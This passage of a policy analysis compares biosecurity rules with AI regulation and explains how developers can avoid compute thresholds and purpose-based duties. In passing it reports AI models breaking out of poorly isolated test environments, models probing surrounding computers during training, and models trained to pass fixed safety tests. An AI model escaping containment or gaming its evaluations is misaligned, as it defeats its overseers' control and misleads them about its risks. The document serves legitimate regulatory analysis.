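The 2026 policy gives applicants more reason to answer carefully. Agencies must look for projects that applicants failed to identify, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of all "no" answers each year. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none. Auditing the full 25% would be a huge task, because every federal life-science proposal needs an answer.

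### Outcomes are hard to predict

An experiment can unintentionally make a pathogen more dangerous. In the best-known case, published in 2001, an Australian pest-control project unexpectedly made a mouse virus much deadlier. A rule based only on the scientists' aims would not have covered it. The 2026 policy is meant to catch such cases by covering risks as well as aims, and by requiring scientists to keep reassessing their work. But the duty to stop arises after the result appears, when the organism may already exist.

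Prediction is harder still because very few projects are dangerous. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 proposals are dangerous, and that reviewers correctly flag 90% of those and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. They would flag 18 dangerous projects and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged projects would be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but any reviewer looking for something rare has this problem. Wrongly flagging harmless projects is tolerable if a flag leads to a short conversation, but much less so if it suspends a grant for a year.

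Regulators also lack good data to learn from. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects reports of laboratory accidents, and that some accidents are never reported outside the institution. Without complete records, it is hard to estimate how often a modified virus might escape, which any comparison of risks and benefits requires. Some researchers reply that other fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data.

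### Most rules follow the money

The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector does about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The 2026 policy applies to that work only indirectly.

| Research | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federally funded | No dangerous gain-of-function research; review of potential cases |
| Privately funded, at an institution that also gets federal life-science money | The institution must look for both kinds and report them to its main federal funder every year |
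| At an institution with no such federal money | Nothing, although the government "strongly" encourages similar oversight |

A university that discovers privately funded gain-of-function research in one of its laboratories must therefore report the work, but the policy only encourages the university to stop it. A company with no federal grants can go ahead as long as it obeys other laws, including the select agent rules. It might later lose eligibility for federal money, but that is a weak deterrent if the company doesn't plan to seek any.

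The government acknowledges this in the policy's first footnote, which says that stopping such research nationwide would need further legislation, and an interagency group will look at options for private work. Bills in Congress would change other parts of the system. The Risky Research Review Act, for example, would create a board whose vote decides whether an agency may fund a project, whereas the new review body only makes recommendations. Neither body would bind a company that pays for its own research.

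### What scientists say about the change

Bhattacharya argues mainly that some research is too risky to pursue under any safeguards. Supporters of the ban point out that an accident could harm people worldwide who had no say in the experiment. They also doubt that the research has produced many medicines, and think that safer methods, such as computer modelling, could answer many of the same questions.

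Opponents say that viruses change anyway, and that scientists who study likely changes in advance can prepare better vaccines. They accept that other methods can provide evidence that a virus could become able to cause a pandemic, but argue that only the experiment can prove it. The disagreement is partly about how much that proof is worth. If strong evidence without proof is enough to start work on a vaccine, the extra certainty may not justify the risk of making the virus.

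Many reactions to the 2026 policy were about its wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but calls the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and objects to combining broad definitions with heavy penalties.

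That last objection is persuasive. A scientist who faces a five-year funding ban for misreading a vague definition will tend to avoid any research close to it, including useful work the policy allows. Guidance with worked examples would help a great deal, and could also determine which of Lipsitch's extremes the policy ends up closer to.

Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Better laboratories would make accidents less likely but would not remove the danger of publishing a method that others could misuse.

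Infection-control specialists were also divided. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Vangie Dennis said the policy highlighted the importance of careful oversight and transparency. Brenna Doran, another consultant, asked what gap a new committee would fill and who would choose its members. Part of the gap may be missed cases, since the 2017 framework produced four referrals and a body that can audit "no" answers may find cases that never reached the old panel. As for the members, federal funding agencies will set up the body and government officials will sit on it, so it will be less independent than the phrase "independent third-party" suggests.

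### Canada's combined system

The Canadian system that Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer is based on a single law, the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which has been fully in force since December 2015. Anyone who works with a pathogen that can cause more than negligible harm to people generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada. The law applies to both companies and universities, whoever funds the research.

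The Act's schedules sort many named pathogens into risk groups. The Act also defines each group by how seriously an organism harms an individual, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments exist. An unlisted organism that fits one of these definitions is still a human pathogen under the Act, so a laboratory that engineers a new organism must assess which group it belongs to and contain it accordingly. An applicant's plan for managing risks must also cover misuse.

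A shorter list of "security sensitive" pathogens and toxins brings stricter duties, such as security clearances for the people who handle them.

In Canada, most laboratories that could make a dangerous organism already need a licence for the organisms they start with. A laboratory still makes the first assessment of whatever it creates, and licensing doesn't make biology easier to predict. But if a laboratory misjudges a new organism, the regulator knows where the laboratory is, can inspect it, and can suspend its licence even if it has never received a government grant.

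## What the biosecurity record does and does not show for AI

Biosecurity regulators have tried two main kinds of trigger: a list of organisms and a description of risky experiments. Each has a rough counterpart in AI law.

| Biosecurity | AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Listed pathogen | Model covered by a law | Loosely: the list names known threats, but a compute threshold selects models by size |
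| Registered possession | Custody of model weights | Well, until somebody publishes the weights |
| Weakened strain that is exempt from registration | Model trained without dangerous knowledge | Well, if nobody can easily put the knowledge back |
| Laboratory containment | Isolated test environment | Well |
| Experiment | Training run, test of an agent, or deployment | Partly: one biological term covers three activities |
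| Seven outcomes in the 2026 US policy | Capability thresholds | Well in form, though the outcomes are all biological |
| None | Scaffold | No match |

A training run is most like a gain-of-function experiment, because it produces something whose abilities its makers can't fully predict. Testing an agent is more like handling a pathogen in a sealed laboratory, where the main danger is escape. Deployment has hardly any counterpart in biosecurity, since no laboratory supplies dangerous pathogens to the public. A former CDC official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that cars and financial products become risky once they are finished, whereas a select agent is dangerous from the start of the research. AI can be dangerous at both stages. The biosecurity record is therefore much more informative about duties during development than those for deployers.

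An AI model's scaffold has no counterpart in biosecurity, because a pathogen needs no software to infect someone. The nearest thing is a hybrid organism. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* gives the example of a virus built from several related strains, which might count as measles, cattle plague or dog distemper and so has no clear place on a list of pathogens. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar problem in AI. An agent that coordinates several specialised biological tools may make dangerous work easier, and a list of individual models would not cover the combination.

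### Whether the comparison is legitimate

Some writers distrust all such comparisons. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and too poorly understood for confident analogies. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology, suggests that a historical case can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially.

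The biosecurity record contains evidence about how regulators and scientists behave, and evidence about the hazard itself. On behavior, it shows that officials add organisms to a list more readily than they remove them, and that agencies refer few of their own projects for review. These habits come from people's incentives, so they would probably recur in AI whether or not a model resembles a virus. Claims about the hazard need more care because they do depend on that resemblance.

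### Checklists for known hazards

Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that AI regulators should combine checklists with case-by-case risk assessment, as Canada does for pathogens. Checklists work when regulators know a hazard is serious and how to control it, as with Ebola. They work badly for hazards that are extreme, uncertain or changing quickly, because experts disagree about what belongs on the list and it soon goes out of date.

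Some AI hazards do suit a checklist. Thieves have an obvious reason to want frontier weights, and security engineers know how to make theft harder. Poor isolation also contributed to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and an inspector could check for it before a test begins. No checklist could settle whether a new model will deceive its users or help a novice make a pathogen. This suggests using checklists for securing weights and containing models, and risk assessment for capabilities and behaviour.

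Anderson-Samways and Acharya's own example of an AI checklist, the Machiavelli benchmark, is less convincing. It gives a model a fixed set of prompts and scores how harmful its responses are. They recognise that a developer could train its model to pass, and recommend keeping such tests secret and changing them often. They also cite a study of about 2,250 violations at select agent laboratories, in which unannounced inspections found more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. Surprise would help less with AI, since a model trained to pass a test will pass it on any day. A published test may therefore be less reliable than a check on a physical safeguard such as a lock, which works even when the inspection is expected.

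They also see the select agent programme as a precedent for licensing AI development as well as deployment. Between 2014 and 2021, CDC received 113 requests to do experiments that might be restricted. Twenty met the definition of a restricted experiment, and CDC refused eight. At about 14 requests a year, experts could consider each one. Frontier training runs are also rare enough to review individually, but tests like OpenAI's, with tens of thousands of agents, are not. A regulator could realistically approve the conditions for such tests and inspect them, but not review every run.

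These figures show that a government can license research and sometimes refuse permission, but not how many AI accidents a licence would prevent. Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that AI experts already favoured some of the ideas they present as lessons, and that the programme merely provides a model for them.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya's case for outside testing has a more direct basis. The US Army's Dugway facility shipped anthrax samples even though its own tests had found concentrations above the permitted level. The health department later suggested considering independent tests, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya guess that Dugway would have found an outsider's result harder to ignore. AI developers also test their own products and decide how to act on the results, under strong commercial pressure.

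Risk assessment demands more of the regulator than a checklist does. Most select agent inspectors have relevant advanced degrees, but a government would struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay people with comparable expertise. One interviewee also thought CDC officials feared liability. People may blame the agency if an inspector misjudges a risk, whereas a laboratory that ignores a checklist is itself at fault. An AI regulator would have the same reason to prefer checklists, even where they work badly.

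### Reading danger from a genome or from weights

The National Research Council found in 2010 that nobody could reliably predict an organism's danger from its genome. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect that AI capabilities may be as hard to predict, and suggest that governments may need a way to pause development until prediction improves.

The comparison supports this less strongly than it first appears to. A scientist has to make an engineered virus and expose animals to it to find out whether it spreads, whereas a developer can find out what a model can do by running it thousands of times. The AI equivalent of reading a genome is estimating a model's abilities from its training compute or weights before anyone runs it, which is unreliable. Running the model provides much better evidence, although the tests need proper containment.

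That evidence still depends on the test conditions. The same weights can score very differently in different scaffolds, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that making a model nobody can misuse is like making a computer nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues that some precautions belong with the model and others with the system or deployment.

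Pathogen rules help show when precautions can be based on an object alone, regardless of its setting. This works well if the object is high-risk in almost every realistic setting. Smallpox virus meets this condition, and Canada bans laboratories from working with it at all. A frontier model does not meet it, because the risk is low in a customer-service chatbot with no tools (Case C) and much higher when many agents run with little supervision (Case A).

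Theft and publication change the calculation, because the developer no longer chooses s. A thief can pick the most dangerous setting available, so the relevant quantity becomes

max over s of r(x, s).

This is a good reason to attach security and release duties to the weights, even if most other duties depend on the setting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends a similar approach for AI-assisted biology, in which reviewers would assess a model's capabilities, intended application and safeguards together, before and throughout the research.

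Even for pathogens, a species name can be too broad a basis for regulation. Most strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* are harmless, but the discovery of toxic ones led CDC to change its rules to list the dangerous strain. Fine-tuned models raise the same difficulty, because a variant may share the original's name and nearly all its weights yet behave very differently.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also adapt the council's "yellow flag" idea. Evaluators would record in a database the behaviours that earlier models showed before doing something dangerous, along with unusual features of their training, such as size or type of data. A new model that matched an entry would get closer scrutiny. OpenAI's finding that attempts to probe surrounding computers became more common during training would be an obvious entry. Access to the database might have to be restricted, since someone could use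 a detailed test for dangerous behaviour to train a model to behave that way.

### From experiments of concern to capabilities of concern

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, draw most closely on the biological rules. For each category of risky research in the 2024 US policy, they give examples of corresponding AI capabilities. Governments and developers would then test biological models for those capabilities, giving priority to any that could help cause a pandemic.

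Pannu and colleagues advise against tying these tests to named pathogens. They quote *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023), which calls such lists "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. Pannu and colleagues would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms, but think they can create false confidence about new technology. Only one of the capabilities they describe, designing viral variants that evade immunity, had been fully demonstrated when they wrote, so most of the tests would look for dangers that had not yet appeared and that a list of known threats could not cover.

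Pannu and colleagues also want thresholds set in advance, each linked to a particular response, such as restricting access to the model. This would avoid the vagueness of the 2026 research policy. But biological models are harder to measure than chatbots, because someone has to make a designed protein to check whether it works, and the check could itself cause an accident. The US government has asked for safer proxy tests.

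The biosecurity method relies on decades of work by biologists on which experiments are dangerous. Cyberattacks and loss of control would need their own lists of capabilities, with much less experience to draw on.

Another proposal attaches controls to training data instead of weights. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much each type would probably add to a model's dangerous capabilities, and proposes rules for newly created data. Covering new data is important because published data, like published weights, is very hard to withdraw. The approach seems promising for specialised biological models, which need data that few laboratories can produce, but it would do little about hacking, which draws on ordinary programming knowledge.

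### What the 2026 policy adds

The 2026 policy strengthens Anderson-Samways and Acharya's criticism of lists, because it no longer relies on a list of organisms.

The biosecurity record provides much less support for risk assessment as the remedy. The new review body had apparently not started work by early December, so it has no track record to judge. Researchers still have to decide for themselves what a substantial risk is, although the U.S. Government says the policy replaces subjective rules with "a single, clear standard". The suspension of tuberculosis projects in 2025 is another warning about applying a broad description of dangerous outcomes before anyone has explained it.

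The select agent list remains in force, so the United States now has both a list and outcome-based review, the combination that Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend. But the list binds both public and private laboratories, while outcome-based review applies mostly to federally funded research. The engineered pathogens that most worry Anderson-Samways and Acharya therefore get the weaker protection. Canada avoids this problem with a single law. An AI law would repeat the American mistake if it required developers to secure weights but left the assessment of new capabilities voluntary.

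### Copies, speed and general use

Pathogens are physical, so regulators can inspect laboratories and control shipments. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, warns against any AI policy that relies heavily on controlling the spread of software or weights, citing American export controls on encryption. Those controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales. Weakened versions made for export also left security flaws, some of which researchers discovered as late as 2023.

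This warning applies more to published weights than to secret ones. A programmer who knew an encryption method could write new software for it, but nobody can rebuild an unreleased frontier model without paying for the training. Registering who holds the weights is therefore reasonable while only a few companies have them, but not once anyone can download a copy.

AI agents change too quickly to be regulated the way select agents are. In 2024 the select agent programme approved about four amendments for each registered organisation, whereas a company that updated an AI agent every week would need 52 a year. Anyone can also assemble a new AI agent from downloaded parts in minutes, so a similar register of individual AI agents would always be out of date.

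Models also have far more uses than pathogens. Few people outside research and medicine need Ebola virus, so strict rules on it inconvenience a few hundred laboratories at most. Businesses of every kind use frontier models for ordinary work, so imposing duties on all those businesses would cost much more. This objection is weaker if the duties apply only to developers.

A compute threshold covers every sufficiently large model, including those nobody has studied, whereas a pathogen list misses anything new. Anderson-Samways and Acharya's main complaint about lists therefore applies less to compute thresholds, but it would apply fully to a law that covered only models with capabilities on a fixed list.

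### Rules without grants

Biology has had review committees since the 1970s, and not only because of federal funding. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on recombinant DNA research in June 1976, on the evening NIH announced its guidelines. A local board met twice a week that autumn and questioned scientists from Harvard and MIT. In February 1977 the city passed its own law. Residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements.

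Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. It has two famous universities and might have done so under almost any rules, so its growth is weak evidence that regulation helps industry. The Cambridge case does show that a government can regulate research it doesn't pay for.

Voluntary restraint would be a poor substitute in AI. Vermeer thinks scientists observed a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s because their field was small and they broadly agreed about the risks. AI researchers have no such agreement, and many of those who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it themselves.

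Funding conditions have little force over frontier AI because private companies do most of the work. *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, notes that even in biology outsiders can see little of what private laboratories do. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for requiring weight security, review before deployment, outside audits or incident reports. The select agent programme and Canada's licensing law are better precedents for such a system than the research policies, because both bind private organisations.

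AI companies control access to their most capable models, which biological laboratories may want. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes requiring laboratories to prove good biosafety practice before they can use a model with high-risk biological capabilities. This requirement would work much like a grant condition, but it could also reach laboratories that receive no public money, unless they could do the same work with an open-weight model.

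## How each kind of rule can be avoided

An American laboratory can escape most of the rules on dangerous experiments by not taking federal money. AI companies can similarly avoid every trigger described so far, usually legally. A developer can train a slightly smaller model, sell an agent in parts, or forbid customers to use a product for anything the law treats as high-risk. In practice, the law can't reach some other people because they are abroad, anonymous or already breaking it. Better drafting can close gaps that companies exploit, but it won't affect criminals who have downloaded a model.

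Regulators often don't need to know why a developer kept a model under a threshold. Many techniques that do this also save money, so developers would use them even without the law. A rule against deliberate avoidance would miss models kept under the threshold only to save money, although they are as dangerous as other models with the same abilities.

### Training just below the line

Stopping a training run a little early makes the model only slightly worse. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, calculate from published scaling data that 14.4% more training compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 2%. So a developer that cut a planned run from 1.14×10^25 operations to just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 would end up with an error only about 2% higher.

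Ball and Ramakrishnan think companies may have an incentive to do this, and that regulators might respond by auditing how developers train their models. Those audits would burden companies and take up scarce government staff time without making anyone much safer. American states could also count compute differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's does not.

Developers can use some techniques to reach the same ability with less training. In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds new parameters and trains the enlarged version. The enlarged model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. A model that would take 1.5×10^25 operations from scratch might take between 3.6×10^24 and 1.2×10^25 with model expansion. It would fall below the EU threshold over most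 of that range, even though the EU also counts the small model's training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a developer uses a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a powerful model below the threshold. A law could treat the new model as a descendant of the old one, but legislators would have to decide how much of the invention must be the old model's work, and whether the new model's own inventions count as well.

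Developers can also shift compute from training to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can make up for using about 100 times less compute in training, the same ratio as in Ansari's illustration. The estimate is based on older models, and the developer has to use the extra compute on every request.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 training run at around $100 million. If the extra inference cost a dollar per request (an invented figure), 100 million requests would cancel even a saving of that size. A popular chatbot might handle that many in days, so this route makes little sense for a mass-market product. It makes much more sense for a company that runs a few thousand difficult jobs, such as searching for software flaws, and such jobs can be among the most dangerous uses.

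### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers or task demonstrations. Pistillo and Villalobos report that a student can need as little as about a tenth of its teacher's compute.

The EU does not count the compute used to train a teacher model toward its student's total. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters took 10^26 operations to train. Generating 500 billion tokens with it takes 10^24 operations, which count toward the student's total if the text stays private. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, including those 500 billion, takes another 3×10^24. The student's total is 4×10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold.

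Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model distilled from it. It is unclear whether this would work in the EU. The European Commission's guidelines list distillation among the ways a provider may develop a model, so under their lifecycle rule the student might count as the same model and inherit the teacher's status. But the annex to those guidelines excludes the teacher's training compute even if the two count as one model.

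A developer can also distil someone else's model, a practice that became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese firms of distilling their models on a large scale. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to CyberScoop, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

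A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation, calling distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. At talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

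People also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, similarly wrote in Just Security that distillation was part of the reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation.

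Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is widespread and can take very little compute. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 to assemble 10,750 examples for training a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 9×10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of the EU threshold. The documents don't show how good Chinese models would be without distillation.

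The dispute is about intellectual property and competition rather than safety law, and the likely motives are cost and a shortage of chips. But distillation weakens a compute threshold whatever the motive, and a safety duty on the teacher model's developer in California does not bind the student model's developer in Beijing.

### The EU's one-third rule

A company that starts from someone else's weights may avoid the duties by not counting as the model's provider. The EU AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, so the Commission supplied a test. The company normally becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

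The 400-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier took 3.6×10^25 operations to train, so the line for modifying it is

3.6×10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.2×10^25.

To cross that line, a modifier would have to train the model on about five trillion more tokens.

| Change | Training compute | Share of the original | Is the modifier over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold | 0 | 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning | 10^24 | 2.8% | No |
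| Extensive retraining | 1.3×10^25 | 36% | Yes |

Fine-tuning with 10^24 operations would be an unusually large project, but it would reach only a twelfth of the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

A new scaffold adds no training compute, however much it improves the model. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the improvements of this kind they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. For this model, a fivefold gain would be equivalent to another 1.44×10^26 operations, which is 12 times the line but counts as zero under the rule. The scaffold's builder might still have duties as the provider of an AI system.

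A company that modifies a model but cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that used 5×10^24 operations to modify the example model would therefore become its provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original figure.

The European Commission set the threshold this high because it wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without heavy regulation. It expects a change above the threshold to involve a lot of new data, which makes documentation and copyright duties relevant. It also thinks the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. The threshold is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would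 treat small and large models unequally. The Commission accepts that few modifications cross the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Even above the threshold, the modifier only has to document its own changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case the modified model does too, and the modifier must also assess and reduce those risks.

The argument about foresight is the Commission's most persuasive reason, but it implies that the original provider can foresee every modification below the threshold. That is a demanding assumption, since it includes anything a stranger could do with almost a third of the original compute. The rule also doesn't cover dangerous changes that take little compute, such as removing a model's guardrails in Case D.

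The one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could still act on a smaller change if it significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, points out that the guidelines don't settle whether successive modifications are counted together. Three rounds of 5×10^24 operations would total 1.5×10^25, although each is less than half the one-third threshold. Orrick advises businesses to keep a running total.

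The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a report on measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Such measurements could catch a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect. But the result would depend on which behaviours the testers chose to measure, and a business might not know its legal position until it had finished the work.

### Selling an agent in pieces

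An agent-level rule usually puts duties on whoever supplies the agent. Suppose one company sells access to a model, another publishes a free scaffold, and a third sells connections to email and bank accounts. A customer can combine the three products in minutes, but none of the companies has supplied an agent. This may be innocent, since specialisation is normal in software, but it looks less so if the companies have the same owner or the scaffold works only with the first company's model.

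Splitting a product requires some extra contracts and makes it less convenient to buy. It also leaves the customer to manage the risks. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which works badly when users have little practical control. A law could treat parts as one product if companies design or market them to work together.

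A company can't avoid the EU's definition of an AI system by calling its agent an assistant or a workflow tool, because the definition includes machines with "varying levels of autonomy". Duties are easier to avoid if they depend on a grade, such as one based on how often a person approves the agent's actions. A company could get a lower grade by adding an approval button, even if a tired employee presses it 2,000 times a day. To detect this, a regulator would have to check how long reviewers take and how often they refuse.

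Frequent small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose a developer must reassess its agent when an update raises the agent's score on a dangerous task by more than five points. If weekly updates each added one point, the score could rise by about 50 points in a year without ever triggering a reassessment. The law can prevent this by requiring the developer to compare each version with the last one assessed, so that the sixth update triggers a new assessment. The developer would have to keep the assessed version and rerun the tests, which is usually cheap for software.

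*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues more generally that regulators have to consider a system's whole lifecycle, because changes to the system can move it into a higher risk category.

### Disclaiming a dangerous purpose

Purpose-based rules give the seller of a general assistant a reason to add a disclaimer prohibiting all sensitive uses, which takes almost no effort.

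Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a disclaimer fails if the provider's other materials contradict it. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it also fails if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from the guidelines' examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk category broadly.

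DLA Piper (2026) sets out a different argument, that users define the intended purpose of tools such as ChatGPT because they decide what to do with them. Users do decide this in practice, but the argument is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends.

A capable assistant can do many of the tasks on the high-risk list, and its provider can easily foresee that some customers will try them. Read strictly, the Commission's draft might leave such a provider no way to avoid the high-risk rules except to block those uses technically. Blocking them would be a better safeguard than a disclaimer, but the provider would have to inspect more of what its customers do, which would reduce their privacy.

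A valid disclaimer shifts the provider's duties to a customer who ignores it. For example, a bank that used the assistant to rank job applicants anyway would take on those duties, possibly without any right to the original seller's documentation.

### Keeping a model inside the company or abroad

A developer can avoid a release trigger by keeping its model internal, which is partly why the legal gap for internal testing matters. This is expensive if the developer gives up all income from the model, but much cheaper if it earns money from the model indirectly, by using it to write the company's software or train a smaller model that the company sells.

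The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating a general-purpose model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased teacher model might qualify if the company could not have built its commercial model without it, although the guidelines do not give that example.

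The EU Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market wherever they are based, so moving abroad does not by itself avoid it. A foreign developer can avoid it by stating clearly and unequivocally that others may not distribute or use its model in the EU. If a European business builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats that business as the model's provider. Regulators can then enforce the rules against that business, but a small business cannot document training data it has never seen, so in practice the rule may work more like a ban on using the model.

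A large foreign company with European customers has sales to lose if it ignores the law, but an anonymous developer with no assets in Europe does not. Regulators have to enforce the law against such a developer through businesses they can reach, such as websites that host model weights and companies that rent out computers.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is often for a law to add up related activity, such as training runs that contribute to one model, successive modifications, or the work of companies with the same owner. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that the US count fine-tuning toward its threshold once the total compute used for fine-tuning exceeds 15% of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 5.4×10^24 operations. They chose this level because it is roughly the smallest increase that reliably improves a model's general abilities,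 and because few small organisations could afford it. Adding up the work of strangers who modify an open-weight model in turn is much harder, because there may be no record of the total.

Regulators can also judge an arrangement by its substance instead of its legal form, as tax authorities do with transactions whose only real purpose is to avoid tax. They could treat three companies that sell parts of one agent as a single seller. For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for students.

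Covering every student of a large teacher would go too far, because a small model trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model could owe the same duties as the frontier model. It would help to cover only students trained on at least a minimum amount of teacher output, and then to test what those students can do. The tenfold reduction would lower the EU threshold to 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos considered this manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models that large by the end of 2024, but there are probably many more now.

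Catch-all clauses, such as the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP, let a regulator cover dangerous cases that the specific rules miss. Duties under such a designation begin when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months. A provider that crosses the threshold without reporting it owes the duties from the moment of crossing and may also be fined. This is fair to developers that honestly stay below the threshold, but it requires officials who can find the models that warrant designation and gather evidence about them.

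Duties on cloud providers would let regulators check some developers' figures against rental records. However, a developer could divide a run of 3.6×10^25 operations equally among four providers, each of which would handle only 9×10^24. Providers would therefore have to report to a central body, which would hold commercially sensitive information. Strict duties might also drive customers to foreign clouds or to their own chips. A start-up with many copies of a small model, as in Case B, might never rent enough hardware to attract attention.

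Some forms of avoidance are almost impossible to detect from outside a company. Employees may be the only people who know that it has an unreleased teacher model or has left a training run out of its compute total. Protecting employees who report this places little burden on honest companies, and California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The protection works best alongside clear rules, because an employee can report a false compute figure more confidently than a suspicion that the company has violated the spirit of the law.

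### Bright lines and open standards

A bright line, such as 10^25 operations, tells companies in advance whether a duty applies. It also tells them how to avoid it. If V(x) is the value of a model trained with x operations, c is the threshold and K is the cost of the duties, a developer that cares only about money will cut its training run to the threshold when

V(x) − V(c) < K.

The developers just above the line have the least to lose by cutting back, so models will tend to gather just below it.

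An open standard, such as whether a change is "significant", is harder to plan around, but companies have to guess how a regulator will apply it. If a company thinks the regulator will apply the duty with probability q, and the penalty for ignoring it is F, the company will comply when qF > K, where K is the cost of complying. With a $15 million penalty and duties that cost $3 million, it will comply if it puts the probability above 20%. A cautious company may therefore comply needlessly or withdraw a harmless product, while an overconfident company may ignore the duty for a dangerous one. American virologists face similar uncertainty over what counts as a "substantial risk" under the 2026 research policy.

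The Commission's one-third rule combines the two approaches, using a number to settle most cases and a broader test as a backstop. Companies will treat the number as the only test if the Commission never uses the broader one, but unpredictable use will deprive small businesses of the certainty the number was meant to give them. Publishing the Commission's decisions with reasons would help, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

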